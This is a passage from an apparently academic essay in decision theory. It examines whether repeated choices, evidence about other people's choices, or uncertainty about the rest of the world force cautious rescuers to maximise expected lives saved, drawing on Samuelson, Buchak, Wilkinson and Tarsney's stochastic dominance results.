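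In support of the principle, Zhao cites a theorem that the economist Stephen Ross published in 1999. Given some conditions on the gambles, an expected-utility maximiser will accept a long enough series of independent gambles with positive expected value, even if they would refuse each gamble alone, provided that U(x)exp(ax) tends to 0 as x tends to minus infinity, for every positive a. This means that the disutility of a loss must grow more slowly than any exponential function of its size. The chance of a large overall loss shrinks exponentially as the series gets longer, so under this condition such losses eventually become too unlikely to outweigh the gains. Zhao extends the result to preferences between two series by considering the differences between the paired prospects. For example, choosing the bold response over the safe one amounts to accepting an even chance of saving 600 more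 people or 400 fewer, which has an expected value of 100 lives.

### How long is long?

In the outbreaks, moderately cautious rescuers switch from the safe response to the bold one while the number of cities is still small. The square-root rescuer switches at three cities, and Buchak's rescuer, with r(p) = p² as before, switches at eight. Buchak's rescuer violates independence, so the effect of the long run on preferences does not depend on that axiom.

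The square-root rescuer needs many more repetitions to prefer a gamble with less favourable odds. In Wilkinson's choice between saving one person for certain and a 1-in-37 chance of saving 38, the gamble's expected value is only 1/37 of a life higher, while its standard deviation is about 6.16 lives. The rescuer comes to prefer this gamble at about 360 repetitions.

For Buchak's rescuer we can work out the answer almost exactly. With r(p) = p², the score of a prospect is the expected value of the worse of two independent draws from it. When many independent payoffs add up to something close to a normal distribution, the worse of two draws is on average about 0.564 standard deviations below the mean. The score for n gambles is therefore roughly

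(38/37)n − 0.564 × 6.16 × √n.

This exceeds n, the number saved by playing safe, only when √n is greater than about 128.6, so n has to be more than about 16,500. At one such choice a day, that would take about 45 years. Wilkinson's 2022 draft suggests that 1,000 repetitions are enough for both rescuers. They are enough for the square-root rescuer, but Buchak's rescuer still values 1,000 gambles at about 917 and 1,000 certain rescues at 1,000.

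The formula also explains why Buchak's rescuer changes preference. The advantage in expected value grows in proportion to n, while the penalty for risk grows only in proportion to √n. A more cautious risk function increases the penalty, but the penalty still grows in proportion to √n. With r(p) = p⁴, the rescuer's preference changes at about 55,000 repetitions. If the options have equal expected values, however, there is no advantage to accumulate. As Wilkinson notes, a cautious rescuer still prefers saving one life for certain to an even chance of saving two, however often the choice recurs.

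### Why exponential utility never changes its ranking

Some expected-utility maximisers never change, even when the expected values differ. Suppose a rescuer has exponential utility, −exp(−an), for some positive a. If the payoffs X₁, …, Xₙ are independent, then

E[exp(−a(X₁ + … + Xₙ))] = E[exp(−aX₁)] × … × E[exp(−aXₙ)].

The exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials, and the expectation of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expectations. Let R be the value of E[exp(−aX)] for one bold response and S its value for one safe response. The expected utility of n bold responses is then −Rⁿ, and that of n safe responses is −Sⁿ. Since R and S are positive, Rⁿ is greater than Sⁿ exactly when R is greater than S, so a rescuer who prefers the safe response once will prefer it for any number of cities. The same holds for a series of different choices, because if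 the safe option has the smaller factor each time, it also has the smaller product.

The rescuer need not be very cautious in the single case. If a is 0.001, then S = exp(−0.4), or about 0.670, and R = 0.5 + 0.5exp(−1), or about 0.684. This rescuer thinks the bold response is as good as saving 380 people for certain, so they choose to save 400 for certain. For 100 cities, they think the bold policy is as good as saving 38,000 for certain, so they choose to save 40,000 for certain, even though the bold policy has a 97 per cent chance of saving more. This rescuer satisfies every von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom, so adding the law of large numbers to the axioms is not enough to justify maximising expected value.

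Zhao would call the rescuer extraordinarily risk-averse, and the rescuer's choices at larger stakes support this. They would rather save 694 people for certain than have an even chance of saving a million, or any other number. But Zhao's formal condition restricts only how utility falls with losses, so it does not exclude everyone with such preferences. Suppose a rescuer's utility from saving x lives is x when x is negative and 1,000(1 − exp(−x/1000)) otherwise. This function meets the condition. Yet the number of lives saved in the outbreaks is never negative, and over that range this rescuer ranks prospects exactly as the exponential rescuer does. Both therefore choose the safe policy however long the series of outbreaks is.

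The problem is the step from accepting gambles to preferring one series to another. Starting from zero, this rescuer would accept a long series of gambles, each with an even chance of saving 600 more people or 400 fewer. They would not give up part of a guaranteed 40,000 for the same series, because their utility function is almost flat at that level. A repaired condition would also have to exclude utility functions that level off this quickly as more people are saved. Excluding them seems reasonable, but the reason for doing so is a judgement about how much risk to take with lives, not a fact about long series.

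### Samuelson's fallacy of large numbers

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson described offering a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, saying he would feel the loss more than the gain, but offered to take 100 such bets. A hundred bets have an expected gain of $5,000 and only about a 1-in-2,300 chance of an overall loss, as Stefánsson calculates in *Is risk aversion irrational?*. Samuelson nevertheless thought his colleague had misunderstood the law of large numbers. He proved that an expected-utility maximiser who would refuse one bet at every level of wealth the series could lead to must also refuse the series.

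The proof works backwards from the last bet. Whatever the first 99 bets have done to the colleague's wealth, the hundredth would lower his expected utility, so 99 bets are better than 100. By the same reasoning, 98 are better than 99, and so on down to none. Stefánsson shows that the argument needs a principle called *event-wise dominance*, which says that if a person would rather keep every possible result of some bets than add a further bet to it, they must prefer those bets without the further one.

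Buchak's rescuer violates event-wise dominance. With r(p) = p² and utility equal to money, one bet scores −$25 at any level of wealth, two bets score −$12.50 and three score about $9.38. Adding the third bet raises the package's score, even though the same person would refuse that bet after learning how the first two had turned out. Stefánsson concludes that event-wise dominance begs the question against people who think risk aversion can be rational. The principle is slightly weaker than the sure-thing principle, so the disagreement is much the same as the one over independence.

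Within expected utility theory, Samuelson's argument depends on his condition that the person would refuse the gamble at every level of wealth. He warns in a footnote that someone whose caution fades as they grow richer might rightly accept a long series. The square-root rescuer's caution fades in this way as more people are safe. If 225 people are already safe, the bold response in the next city has an expected utility of 0.5 × √1,225 + 0.5 × √225 = 25, the same as the safe response (√625 = 25). With more than 225 already safe, the rescuer prefers to be bold. The exponential rescuer's caution never fades. *When to Accept a Sequence of Gambles* (Hammarlid 2002) reports Ross's result that only linear and exponential utility functions reject the same gambles at every level of wealth.

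A rescuer can still refuse one particular gamble at every level without having exponential utility. In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson offers a theorem on which expected utility and expected value eventually give the same ranking of repeated prospects with unequal expected values, as long as the person's absolute risk aversion (−u″/u′, a measure of how sharply the utility function bends) always rises or always falls with the payoff. This condition is too weak. The utility function −exp(−n/1000) − exp(−n/500) meets it, because its absolute risk aversion falls steadily as n rises. But the safe response has higher expected utility under each of the function's two terms for any number of cities, and therefore under their sum, so risk aversion never falls far enough to make the bold response acceptable.

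People who become less cautious as they get richer can find a short series of bets less attractive than a single bet. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, considers people whose utility is −1/W, where W is their wealth in dollars. Someone with $401 would just accept Samuelson's bet once but would refuse to take it twice. Two losses would leave them with $201, and at that level each further dollar lost matters a great deal to them. Someone with the same utility function would need $1,103 to accept 11 bets together.

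Samuelson also distinguished adding risks from dividing them. A hundred bets risking $1 to win $2 would have suited his colleague better than a hundred at the original size, because any smooth utility curve is nearly straight over small amounts. Similarly, suppose the exponential rescuer with a = 0.001 could replace the bold response to a single outbreak with 100 independent treatments, each with an even chance of saving ten people. The rescuer would consider this as good as saving about 499 people for certain, and would choose it over the safe 400. Spreading a fixed effort over many independent projects therefore brings this rescuer close to risk-neutrality, but facing more outbreaks of the same size does not.

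### From the series to the single choice

Even a rescuer who prefers the bold policy for 100 cities needs a reason to apply it in this one. For the square-root rescuer, the gap between preferring the policy and having a reason to follow it now is small. For an expected-utility maximiser who looks ahead, the best next step is always part of the best plan, so she will usually be bold early in a long series without any special resolve. If the bold response has failed every time and only one city remains, her best plan includes choosing the safe response there.

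Buchak's rescuer does face a conflict between the policy they prefer overall and the choices they would make city by city. They value the bold policy for 100 cities at about 47,200 lives. But in the last city the bold response adds 250 to the score and the safe one adds 400, however many people the rescuer has already saved. If they expect to play safe in the last city, the same comparison applies to the city before it, and so on back to the first. A rescuer who reasons this way, which decision theorists call *sophisticated choice*, saves 40,000 people and forgoes a policy they value more highly. Thoma points out that this reasoning works only if the rescuer knows which choice is last. If there is always a good chance of many more choices, even a sophisticated rescuer may be bold.

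Zhao relies instead on resolute choice, or keeping to the best plan. Besides giving weight to the past, this has the further awkward result that a young official with many decisions ahead should choose the bold response, while an official in a second city who faces an identical outbreak but is about to retire may choose the safe one. Zhao accepts this, replying that past commitments such as promises do affect what we ought to do, and that someone who ignores their own long-term preferences hardly thinks of themselves as one person over time. Zhao adds that if permitting risk aversion has strange consequences, they may count against risk aversion itself. The reply about promises seems weak for rescues, because a promise gives somebody a claim, whereas the official's being close to retirement gives nobody in the second city a claim.

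Zhao's other argument relies on *rule consequentialism*, the view that each person should follow the rule that would have the best results if everyone followed it. Health agencies around the world together make far more decisions than any one official, so the series of decisions is long even for an official about to retire. One objection is that an official controls only one agency, and whatever the others do, Buchak's rescuer may prefer to add a safe response to the total. Zhao answers that such an official would be claiming, without any special ground, an exemption from a rule they want everyone else to follow. This will convince people who already think of morality as a set of rules for equals, but it gives no reason to change to someone who chooses by the likely results of their own action.

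Thoma reaches a similar conclusion from a problem about how to describe a decision. Suppose a commuter with Buchak's preferences can cycle to work or take a train that may be early or late, and that the stakes, measured in utility, match those of Samuelson's bet. The commuter should cycle on both days if they consider two days together, but take the train every day if they consider three. Thoma argues that rational people should try to choose as they would if they considered their whole lives together. Buchak proved that, as a gamble is repeated, its average risk-weighted value approaches its expected utility. A resolute person who chooses this way will therefore treat small risks almost as an ordinary expected-utility maximiser would. If utility equals the number of lives saved, that means maximising the expected number of lives saved.

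Buchak can welcome part of this. Buchak's theory makes sense of the choices of Samuelson's colleague, and Buchak has objected to Samuelson's argument on the grounds that we cannot fully describe taking a bet without knowing what choices will come later. But Thoma argues that people who follow Buchak's theory face a dilemma. If they take the long view, the risk function hardly affects their small choices. If they may take as long or short a view as they like, almost any pattern of choices is permissible, and the risk function no longer describes a settled attitude to risk.

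The dilemma concerns small stakes, but Wilkinson objects that large stakes matter most. Suppose Buchak's rescuer expects to make 10,000 later choices, each with an independent even chance of saving two people. They will then take an even chance of saving 300 people over saving 100 for certain, which they would not do otherwise. But they will still choose to save 200 for certain over an even chance of saving 600. However many later choices they expect, they will choose the safer option if the stakes are high enough. Wilkinson gives the example of Katharine McCormick, a philanthropist who had to decide whether to fund research into the contraceptive pill. A theory that disagreed with expected value only about decisions like hers would still be an important rival.

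### Evidence about other people's choices

Wilkinson's paper on evidentialism offers a way to make even a unique choice part of a long series. *Evidential decision theory* evaluates an option by how likely each outcome is given that one chooses it, counting the choice itself as evidence. *Causal decision theory* considers only what the choice would cause. In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains $1 million if a reliable predictor expected you to take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. Evidentialists recommend taking only the opaque box, because doing so is strong evidence that the million is there. Causal theorists recommend taking both boxes, because the choice cannot change what is in them.

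Suppose that many other people, most of them far away, face moral choices like yours and tend to decide as you do. If you choose the bold response, you learn that more of them probably choose it too. Assuming that value is additive and that distant lives count as much as nearby ones, an evidentialist should compare the total results of all these choices. Choosing how to respond to a single outbreak then amounts to choosing between two long series, without needing resolute choice or a rule that everyone follows.

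With a finite number of such people, the earlier limits still apply. Buchak's rescuer might need about 16,500 perfectly correlated choices before preferring the 1-in-37 chance of saving 38 lives to saving one for certain, and the exponential rescuer would never be bold in the outbreaks. Wilkinson therefore turns to cosmological theories on which the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many people in nearly the same situation. He warns against inferring the answer from the finite cases. If we keep doubling a square's width and halving its height, its area stays the same at every step, but we cannot conclude that an infinitely wide line of no height has that area.

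Wilkinson instead compares infinite worlds using a principle called *Expansionism*. One world is better than another if, whatever point we start from, the total difference in value within a growing sphere eventually becomes positive and stays positive. By the strong law of large numbers, the world in which everyone takes the option with the higher expected value is better with probability 1. Wilkinson concludes that any theory with even a weak dominance principle must favour that option, whatever the theory's attitude to risk. Someone could repeat Zhao's point that probability 1 is not certainty, but few people would want to base their caution on an event of probability zero. If the expected values are equal, the total favours neither world permanently, and the argument usually leaves the two options incomparable.

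One objection is that you may already learn all you can about similar people from your inclination towards the safe response, so acting on it gives you no further evidence. Wilkinson replies that these people resemble you both in their inclinations and in how they respond to them. Another objection is that some people may tend to choose the opposite of what you choose. If they were the majority, the argument would favour the option with the lower expected value. Wilkinson thinks it reasonable to infer from the people we know that such people are a minority. We might also doubt that the universe is infinite. Wilkinson answers that even a moderate probability of an infinite gain should outweigh a finite loss, although a rescuer whose utility has an upper limit could deny this.

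The assumption of independent results is harder to defend. Wilkinson appeals to a version of the law of large numbers that allows payoffs to be correlated, as long as the correlation fades towards zero as the people get further apart. That is plausible for a coin toss or the weather during a rescue, but much less so when the uncertainty is about whether a drug can work at all. The same chemistry would determine whether it works for every distant copy of the patient, so the infinite series would be as risky as the single choice.

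This argument should persuade only people who accept evidential decision theory, not causal theorists. Wilkinson also allows that people can treat the result as an objection to evidentialism if they are more confident that caution with lives is permissible than that choices matter as evidence.

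## Stochastic dominance when the rest of the world is uncertain

Unlike the long-run arguments, which depend on many further choices by the same person or by others, Tarsney's argument depends only on our uncertainty about how much value the rest of the world contains. Given that uncertainty, an option with higher expected value can stochastically dominate its alternative in a single choice, even if it would not do so in isolation. The only principle of choice the argument needs is that we should never choose a stochastically dominated option. Tarsney developed the argument in drafts of *Exceeding Expectations* and published it in *Noûs* as *Expected Value, to a Point*.

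### Why reject dominated options

The main argument for this principle combines two ideas. The first is that we should not choose an option if another is at least as good in every state of the world and better in some. The second, which Russell calls Stochasticism in *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*, is that an option's value depends only on its prospect.

We can see how they work together in the case of the two tickets. The Heads ticket pays $1 on heads, and the Tails ticket pays $2 on tails. A third ticket that paid $2 on heads would have the same prospect as the Tails ticket, so those two would be equally good. It would also pay more than the Heads ticket on heads and the same on tails, so it would be better than the Heads ticket. The Tails ticket must therefore be better than the Heads ticket too.

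The same reasoning works whenever the probabilities are fractions. Suppose a draw from n equally likely balls settles what each option pays. We can renumber the balls separately for each option, from its lowest payoff on ball 1 to its highest on ball n, without changing either prospect. If O stochastically dominates P, then O now pays at least as much as P on every ball and, since the prospects differ, more on some. If O instead paid less than P on some ball k, where P pays x, then P would pay at least x on ball k and every later ball, but O could do so only on the later ones. P would then have a higher chance than O of paying at least x, which contradicts the assumption that O dominates.

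Stochasticism is the same assumption as premise 3 of the equal-chances argument, so Diamond's worry about fairness also applies to it. Tarsney answers such worries by saying that if it matters which state produces a payoff, the payoff should already reflect this. Someone who would rather win nothing with a Heads ticket than with a Tails ticket has described the payoffs incompletely. If only the number of people saved matters, it makes no difference which ball saves them.

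Tarsney also argues more informally that nobody could find a good reason to choose a dominated option. Suppose someone defends one because it might save at least 100 people. The dominant option is at least as likely to save that many, and the same reply works for any other number. If they instead worry about how badly the dominant option could turn out, the dominated option is at least as likely to turn out that badly.

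Theories that allow more kinds of risk aversion than the orthodox one also satisfy the principle. Under Buchak's formula, raising some of the chances of reaching higher payoffs without lowering any can't reduce a prospect's score, and it increases the score if r always rises with p. The economist John Quiggin's rank-dependent theory, which has the same form, also satisfies dominance. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory to describe how people actually choose. Its original version allowed choices of dominated options, and Tarsney notes that a revised version replaced it largely for that reason. Evidential and causal decision theorists use different probabilities in Newcomb's problem, but both reject options that are dominated under the probabilities they use.

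The usual definition of dominance goes wrong when some outcomes are incomparable. Russell describes a writer who wants good coffee and a calm atmosphere. For the writer, neither is better than the other, but they are not equally good. One café has a 2/3 chance of offering both and a 1/3 chance of being closed. Another is always open, and has a 1/3 chance each of offering both, only the coffee or only the calm. For every possible outcome, the first café is at least as likely as the second to provide something at least as good. The usual definition therefore makes the first café dominant, although it has a 1/3 chance of the worst outcome and the second has none. If finding the café closed is bad enough, the writer should go to the second.

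Russell's amended definition goes back to lining up outcomes. One option dominates another only if we can pair their outcomes, keeping each option's probabilities the same, so that the first always turns out at least as well as the second. The cafés fail this test because we would have to pair the closed café with something better. A simpler repair is to compare the chances of reaching a set of acceptable outcomes, such as getting at least one of the two good things (2/3 against 1). This works for the cafés, but Russell shows that it can fail when, for instance, any gain in love outweighs any amount of money. All these definitions agree when payoffs are real numbers, so we can keep the usual one for lives saved.

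By itself, stochastic dominance settles very little about risk. It does not even require us to prefer a 0.5 chance of saving 1,000 people to a 0.51 chance of saving ten, and it does not rank a 0.5 chance of saving 30 people against saving any number from 1 to 29 for certain.

### Adding the rest of the world

Tarsney includes the rest of the world in the prospect of each option. The total value is then the sum of the *local payoff*, which he calls the simple payoff and which depends on the present choice, and the background, which is everything else. For someone choosing a retirement fund who cares only about their final wealth, the local payoff is what the shares will be worth, and the background is the value of all their other assets. For someone who cares about the total amount of value in the world, the background includes all the other lives in it, and nobody knows how many there are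 or how well they go. *Background uncertainty* is uncertainty about the background, provided that the background is independent of which option we choose and of how that option turns out.

In Tarsney's main example, the choice is between doing nothing and a gamble with an even chance of saving two people or causing one death. This is the original pair of rescues with one life subtracted from every payoff. Saving one person for certain becomes 0, and an even chance of saving three or nobody becomes an even chance of +2 or −1. Subtracting the same amount from both options cannot affect whether one dominates the other, so any result about this example also applies to the original rescues.

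Without a background, neither option dominates. Now suppose the background is equivalent to some unknown whole number of lives, and consider the chance that the total is at least 1,000. The gamble can affect whether we reach 1,000 in two ways:

- If the background is 998 or 999, doing nothing falls short, but the gamble reaches 1,000 if it saves two people.
- If the background is exactly 1,000, doing nothing is enough, but the gamble falls short if it causes a death.

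Because each result of the gamble has a probability of 0.5, the gamble gives a better chance of reaching 1,000 than doing nothing does if a background of 998 or 999 is more likely than a background of 1,000. If we have no idea which of the three numbers is most likely, a background of 998 or 999 should be about twice as likely as one of 1,000. The same comparison applies to every other total, and if the gamble gives a better chance of reaching each one, it stochastically dominates doing nothing.

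Doing nothing leaves the background distribution unchanged, while the gamble replaces it with an even mixture of two copies, one shifted up by two lives and the other down by one. If the distribution is wide and smooth, then at every point the upward shift raises the chance of an outcome at least that good by more than the downward shift lowers it.

However, the gamble may fail to dominate if the background distribution has a sharp lower edge. Suppose the background is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 999. Doing nothing is certain to leave a total of at least 0, whereas the gamble has a 1-in-2,000 chance of leaving a total of −1. The gamble therefore doesn't dominate, even though it is at least as likely as doing nothing to reach or exceed any total above 0. It can dominate only if the background probabilities fall away gradually on the low side.

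### How wide the background has to be

Tarsney often uses a Laplace distribution, which has a peak in the middle and falls away exponentially on both sides. If the centre is 0 and the scale is s, the density at x is

(1/2s) exp(−|x|/s).

Half the probability lies within about 0.69s of the centre. The centre's position does not matter because moving it shifts the totals under both options equally.

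Consider a total t far down in the lower tail. The chance that the background is below t is ½exp(t/s). If X is the gamble's local payoff, the total falls below t when the background falls below t − X. The chance of this is the expectation of ½exp((t − X)/s), which equals

½exp(t/s) × E[exp(−X/s)].

In the lower tail, choosing the gamble therefore multiplies the chance of falling below any given total by E[exp(−X/s)]. The gamble can dominate only if this factor is at most 1. With an even chance of +2 or −1, that means

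0.5exp(1/s) + 0.5exp(−2/s) ≤ 1.

If we write y for exp(1/s) and multiply through by 2y², the condition becomes y³ − 2y² + 1 ≤ 0, which factorises as (y − 1)(y² − y − 1) ≤ 0. Since y is greater than 1, it can be at most (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.618. The scale s must therefore be at least 1/ln 1.618, or about 2.08 lives.

If the gamble improves our chances of reaching any total in the lower tail, it improves our chances of reaching every other total too. The gamble does worst where background values just below a total are much less likely than those just above it. A Laplace density never changes by more than a factor of exp(1/s) per life, and it rises by exactly that factor in the lower tail, so the lower tail is the worst case.

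We can apply the same method to the earlier choices. When both options are risky, we compare their values of E[exp(−X/s)]. In the choice between 1,000 people for certain and a 0.01 chance of 1,001, the difficulty is in the upper tail, so we compare E[exp(X/s)] instead.

| Fewer expected lives | More expected lives | Scale s needed for dominance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,001 at 0.01 | 1,000 for certain | 0.22 lives |
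| 1 for certain | 3 at 0.5 | 2.08 lives |
| 10 at 0.51 | 1,000 at 0.5 | 2.54 lives |
| 100 for certain | Allais's riskier rescue | 50.3 lives |
| 1 for certain | 38 at 1/37 | 690 lives |
| 400 for certain | 1,000 at 0.5 | 1,216 lives |

A tiny amount of background uncertainty rules out the strangest preferences. Someone even slightly unsure how many other people will survive would be choosing a dominated option if they took a 0.51 chance of saving ten over a 0.5 chance of saving 1,000. The last two choices need far more uncertainty. When a gamble's advantage is small compared with its risk, the scale of uncertainty needed is roughly E[X²]/(2E[X]), where X is the gamble's payoff minus that of the certain alternative. The 1-in-37 gamble needs a scale of hundreds of lives because its expected advantage is only 1/37 of a life. Doubling all the payoffs in a choice doubles the scale needed.

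The second Allais choice, between a 0.11 chance of saving 100 people and a 0.10 chance of saving 150, needs the same scale as the first, because whatever the options have in common cancels out when we compare their expectations. Once s is above about 50 lives, the bolder option dominates on both days. Buchak's rescuer accepts dominance, so they can no longer be cautious on the first day and bold on the second. They make the same two choices as a risk-neutral rescuer, without having to accept independence.

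### Tarsney's sufficient condition

The background need not have a Laplace distribution. Tarsney proved a more general condition, which he first called the Upper Bound Theorem and renamed the Sufficiency Theorem in a later draft. It compares the background with three quantities. To find them for options O and P with whole-number payoffs, we go through the levels of local payoff one life at a time:

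- The upside U is the sum of the amounts by which O is more likely than P to reach a level.
- The downside D is the sum of the amounts by which O is less likely than P to reach a level.
- The range L is the distance between the best and worst local payoffs.

The difference in expected value between the options is U − D. Let R be the largest ratio between the background's densities at any two points no further apart than L. The theorem is that O dominates P if U/D is greater than R. For payoffs that are not whole numbers, integrals replace the sums.

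To prove this, let t be any total. A difference between the options at local payoff level x affects whether we reach t only if the background is close to t − x, so we weight each difference by the background's density there. The points where we need the density all lie within a stretch of length L, so if the lowest density is m, the highest is at most Rm. The improvements in the chance of reaching t therefore add up to at least mU, and the reductions to at most RmD. If U is greater than RD, the improvements outweigh the reductions for every t, so O dominates P.

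Compared with doing nothing, the gamble that saves two people or causes one death has a 0.5 higher chance of reaching +1 and a 0.5 higher chance of reaching +2, so U is 1. Its chance of reaching 0 is 0.5 lower, so D is 0.5. The payoffs are three lives apart, and U/D is 2. The gamble therefore dominates if the background's density changes by less than a factor of 2 over any three lives. A Laplace distribution meets this condition if s is more than 3/ln 2, or about 4.33 lives. The exact threshold for dominance is 2.08 lives. The theorem's threshold is higher because it covers the worst possible arrangement of densities, with the highest density wherever the gamble does worse and the lowest wherever it does better.

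The theorem is useful only if R is finite. Tarsney therefore concentrates on backgrounds with *large tails*, meaning that their tails shrink no faster than exponentially. More exactly, he requires an upper limit r on the proportional rate at which the density changes, which makes R at most exp(rL). If we stretch such a background to k times its original width, r becomes r/k, and R approaches 1 as k grows. Whenever O has the higher expected local value, U/D is greater than 1, so O dominates P once the background is wide enough. No independent background can make an option with a lower expected local value dominate. As the background gets wider, the ranking by dominance therefore approaches the ranking by expected local value. The economists Luciano Pomatto, Philipp Strack and Omer Tamuz independently noticed the same phenomenon. They proved that, under mild conditions, for any two options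 with different expected values there is an independent background that makes the one with the higher expected value dominate.

A normal distribution does not have large tails, since its density falls away faster and faster. Suppose the background is normal with a standard deviation of 100 lives. The gamble improves our chance of reaching every total down to about 4,800 lives below the centre, but worsens it for lower totals. The background has less than a 1-in-10⁵⁰⁰ chance of being that low. The gamble therefore does not strictly dominate, and someone who respects dominance may refuse it. But to refuse it for this reason, they would have to give enormous weight to totals they have practically no chance of getting. The failure of dominance therefore does little to justify ordinary caution, although it does mean that the exact result depends on the shape of the tails.

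### How closely dominance follows expected value

Tarsney measures how much freedom remains with a Laplace background that has a 95 per cent chance of being within 500 lives of its centre. This makes s equal to 500/ln 20, or about 167 lives. He varies the gamble so that it causes one death with probability 0.5, saves two people with probability p, and otherwise changes nothing. Its expected value is 2p − 0.5, which is positive if p is above 0.25. By the lower-tail calculation, it dominates doing nothing if

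p > 0.5(exp(1/s) − 1)/(1 − exp(−2/s)),

which is about 0.25226. A cautious rescuer may therefore refuse the gamble while its expected value is positive only if p is between 0.25 and 0.25226. At the top of that range, the expected value is still less than 0.005 of a life. Tarsney also tries a Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails, with the same 95 per cent range. The threshold rises slightly, to 0.25969. Tails that are heavier than exponential do not make dominance any easier in this case.

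The changes in probability are small. If p is 0.5, the gamble raises the chance of a total at or above the centre from 0.5 to about 0.5015. But there is no total that the rescuer has a better chance of reaching by doing nothing, and the gamble is worth half a life in expected value. Such small changes may still not seem like much of a reason to risk a life.

With the same background, an even chance of saving 30 people now dominates saving 14 or fewer for certain, and saving 16 or more for certain dominates the gamble. Only a certain rescue of exactly 15 people, the gamble's expected value, remains unranked against it.

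Without background uncertainty, Tarsney's rule of forbidding only dominated options lets a rescuer give up saving 10 people for this gamble, and then give up the gamble to save 9. Adding background uncertainty makes the rule require the first exchange and forbid the second, even if the second offer comes as a surprise. The rule still leaves more freedom at higher stakes. An even chance of saving 60 people neither dominates nor is dominated by saving any number from 28 to 32 for certain, so a rescuer could give up saving 32 for the gamble and then give up the gamble to save 28. Background uncertainty makes such losses smaller but does not eliminate them.

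### Why theories of risk converge

These results apply to everyone who rejects dominated options, whatever else they think about risk. Buchak's rescuer, with r(p) = p², values an even chance of +2 or −1 at −0.25 on its own, so they refuse it. If they add the gamble to Tarsney's Laplace background, it raises their score by about 0.497, close to its expected value of 0.5. As we saw, this rescuer's score is the expected value of the worse of two independent draws. Two draws from the background differ by 250 lives on average, so a gamble whose outcomes differ by only three lives rarely changes which draw is worse. The rescuer is as averse to risk as before, but nearly all the risk they face comes from the background, and their choice can't reduce it.

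The argument does not need continuity either. Suppose a rescuer's first priority is to maximise the chance that the total reaches some critical level, and they use expected value only to break ties. This ranking violates continuity, but the gamble raises the chance of reaching every level, including the critical one, so they must accept it. A rescuer who cared instead about the chance that their own action saves somebody could still refuse, because the argument applies only to people who rank options by total value.

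The bold response dominates the safe one if the background has a scale s of at least 1,216 lives. The exponential rescuer with a = 0.001, who would choose the safe response to the outbreaks however many there were, is not a counterexample. This rescuer's utility falls so steeply as the total gets worse that, with such a background, both responses have an expected utility of minus infinity, so their theory no longer ranks the two. Expected utility is finite only if a is less than 1/s, and any exponential rescuer who meets that condition here will choose the bold response.

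A gamble dominates doing nothing under a Laplace background with scale s exactly when a rescuer with an exponential utility function and a = 1/s would find it at least as good as doing nothing. So the wider the background, the less cautious about local payoffs anyone who respects dominance can be. If s is 167 lives, they can be no more cautious than an exponential rescuer with a = 0.006.

Because dominance depends only on how the totals rank, the argument assumes little about the value of outcomes. If more lives are always better, the gamble dominates whether the value of a world is proportional to the number of lives or to its square root. Someone who thinks that the tenth life adds less value than the first must still rank local options approximately by the expected number of lives. We do need a scale on which local and background payoffs add up, but Tarsney points out that we can construct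 one without relying on anyone's attitudes to risk. Roughly, we find out which improvements in the background would compensate for which local losses. If one more life elsewhere always makes up for one fewer life here, the scale is the number of lives. Whether utility is linear in lives, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms left open, therefore hardly matters for these choices.

Tarsney offers the result to those who accept the orthodox axioms as an addition to their theory. They may keep any increasing utility function with a finite expectation, but if the background is wide enough and has large tails, they will choose almost as if they were maximising expected local value. He also offers it to those who doubt independence or continuity. They can reach nearly the same choices by rejecting only dominated options, which is the view he defends in the drafts. Neither group has to accept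 that an option is better because its expected value is higher. The agreement with expected value is only approximate, and it can fail when an option's advantage comes from a tiny probability of an enormous payoff.

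## A proof from dominance and indifference to the background

Tarsney's argument applies only to people who are uncertain about the rest of the world. A rescuer who knew exactly how many people were alive elsewhere could still save one life for certain instead of gambling on three. We can extend the argument to this rescuer by adding background independence, the premise that the rest of the world doesn't affect how two options rank, as long as it is independent of them. Then if the gamble is better against an uncertain background, it is also better against a known one. Background independence and stochastic dominance together imply that an option with a higher expected value is always better.

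### Turning a higher expected value into dominance

The proof relies on a theorem by Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2019), in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*. For any prospects X and Y with finite expected values, if E[X] is greater than E[Y], there is a prospect Z, independent of both, such that X + Z stochastically dominates Y + Z.

To see why, let F_X(x) be the chance that X yields at most x, and define F_Y(x) in the same way. The difference in expected value is then

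E[X] − E[Y] = ∫ [F_Y(x) − F_X(x)] dx,

where the integral covers all values of x. In the original rescues, let X be the gamble on saving three people and Y the certain rescue of one. For x between 0 and 1, the bracket is −0.5, because only the gamble can save nobody. For x between 1 and 3, it is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The positive stretch is twice as long as the negative one, so the integral is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 lives, the gap between expected values of 1.5 and 1.

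Now add a background Z with density f. At any total t, the two cumulative distributions differ by

F_{Y+Z}(t) − F_{X+Z}(t) = ∫ [F_Y(x) − F_X(x)] f(t − x) dx.

X + Z dominates Y + Z if this difference is never negative and is sometimes positive. The integral is the same as before, except that the density of Z weights each bracket. If the weights are nearly equal, the integral has the same sign as E[X] − E[Y].

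The hard part is keeping the ratios between the weights close to 1 at every total, including those far out in the tails. As we saw with Tarsney's theorem, a wide enough Laplace background does this whenever the payoffs of X and Y are bounded. Fritz, Mu and Tamuz (2019), in *Monotone additive statistics on heavy-tailed convolution semigroups*, extend this to unbounded payoffs, provided that the tails of X and Y shrink at least exponentially. For the general case, Pomatto and colleagues build Z by adding a random number of independent terms, usually zero, to a normal variable. For an even chance of winning $12 or losing $10, their background has a standard deviation of $3,525, and the probability that no terms are added to the normal variable is about 0.99.

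No background can produce the opposite result. If we integrate the difference between the two cumulative distributions over all totals, we get E[X] − E[Y] again. If X + Z dominates Y + Z, that difference is never negative and sometimes positive, so its integral is positive and X has the higher expected value.

### From the theorem to the ranking

The rest of the proof is short:

1. Suppose X has a higher expected value than Y.
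2. By the theorem, there is an independent Z such that X + Z stochastically dominates Y + Z.
3. By stochastic dominance, X + Z is better than Y + Z.
4. By background independence, X is better than Y.

For the original rescues, we can take Z to be a Laplace background with a scale of three lives, since any scale of at least 2.08 is enough. Everyone who respects dominance must prefer the gamble against that background. If they also accept background independence, they must prefer the gamble when they know exactly how many other people will survive.

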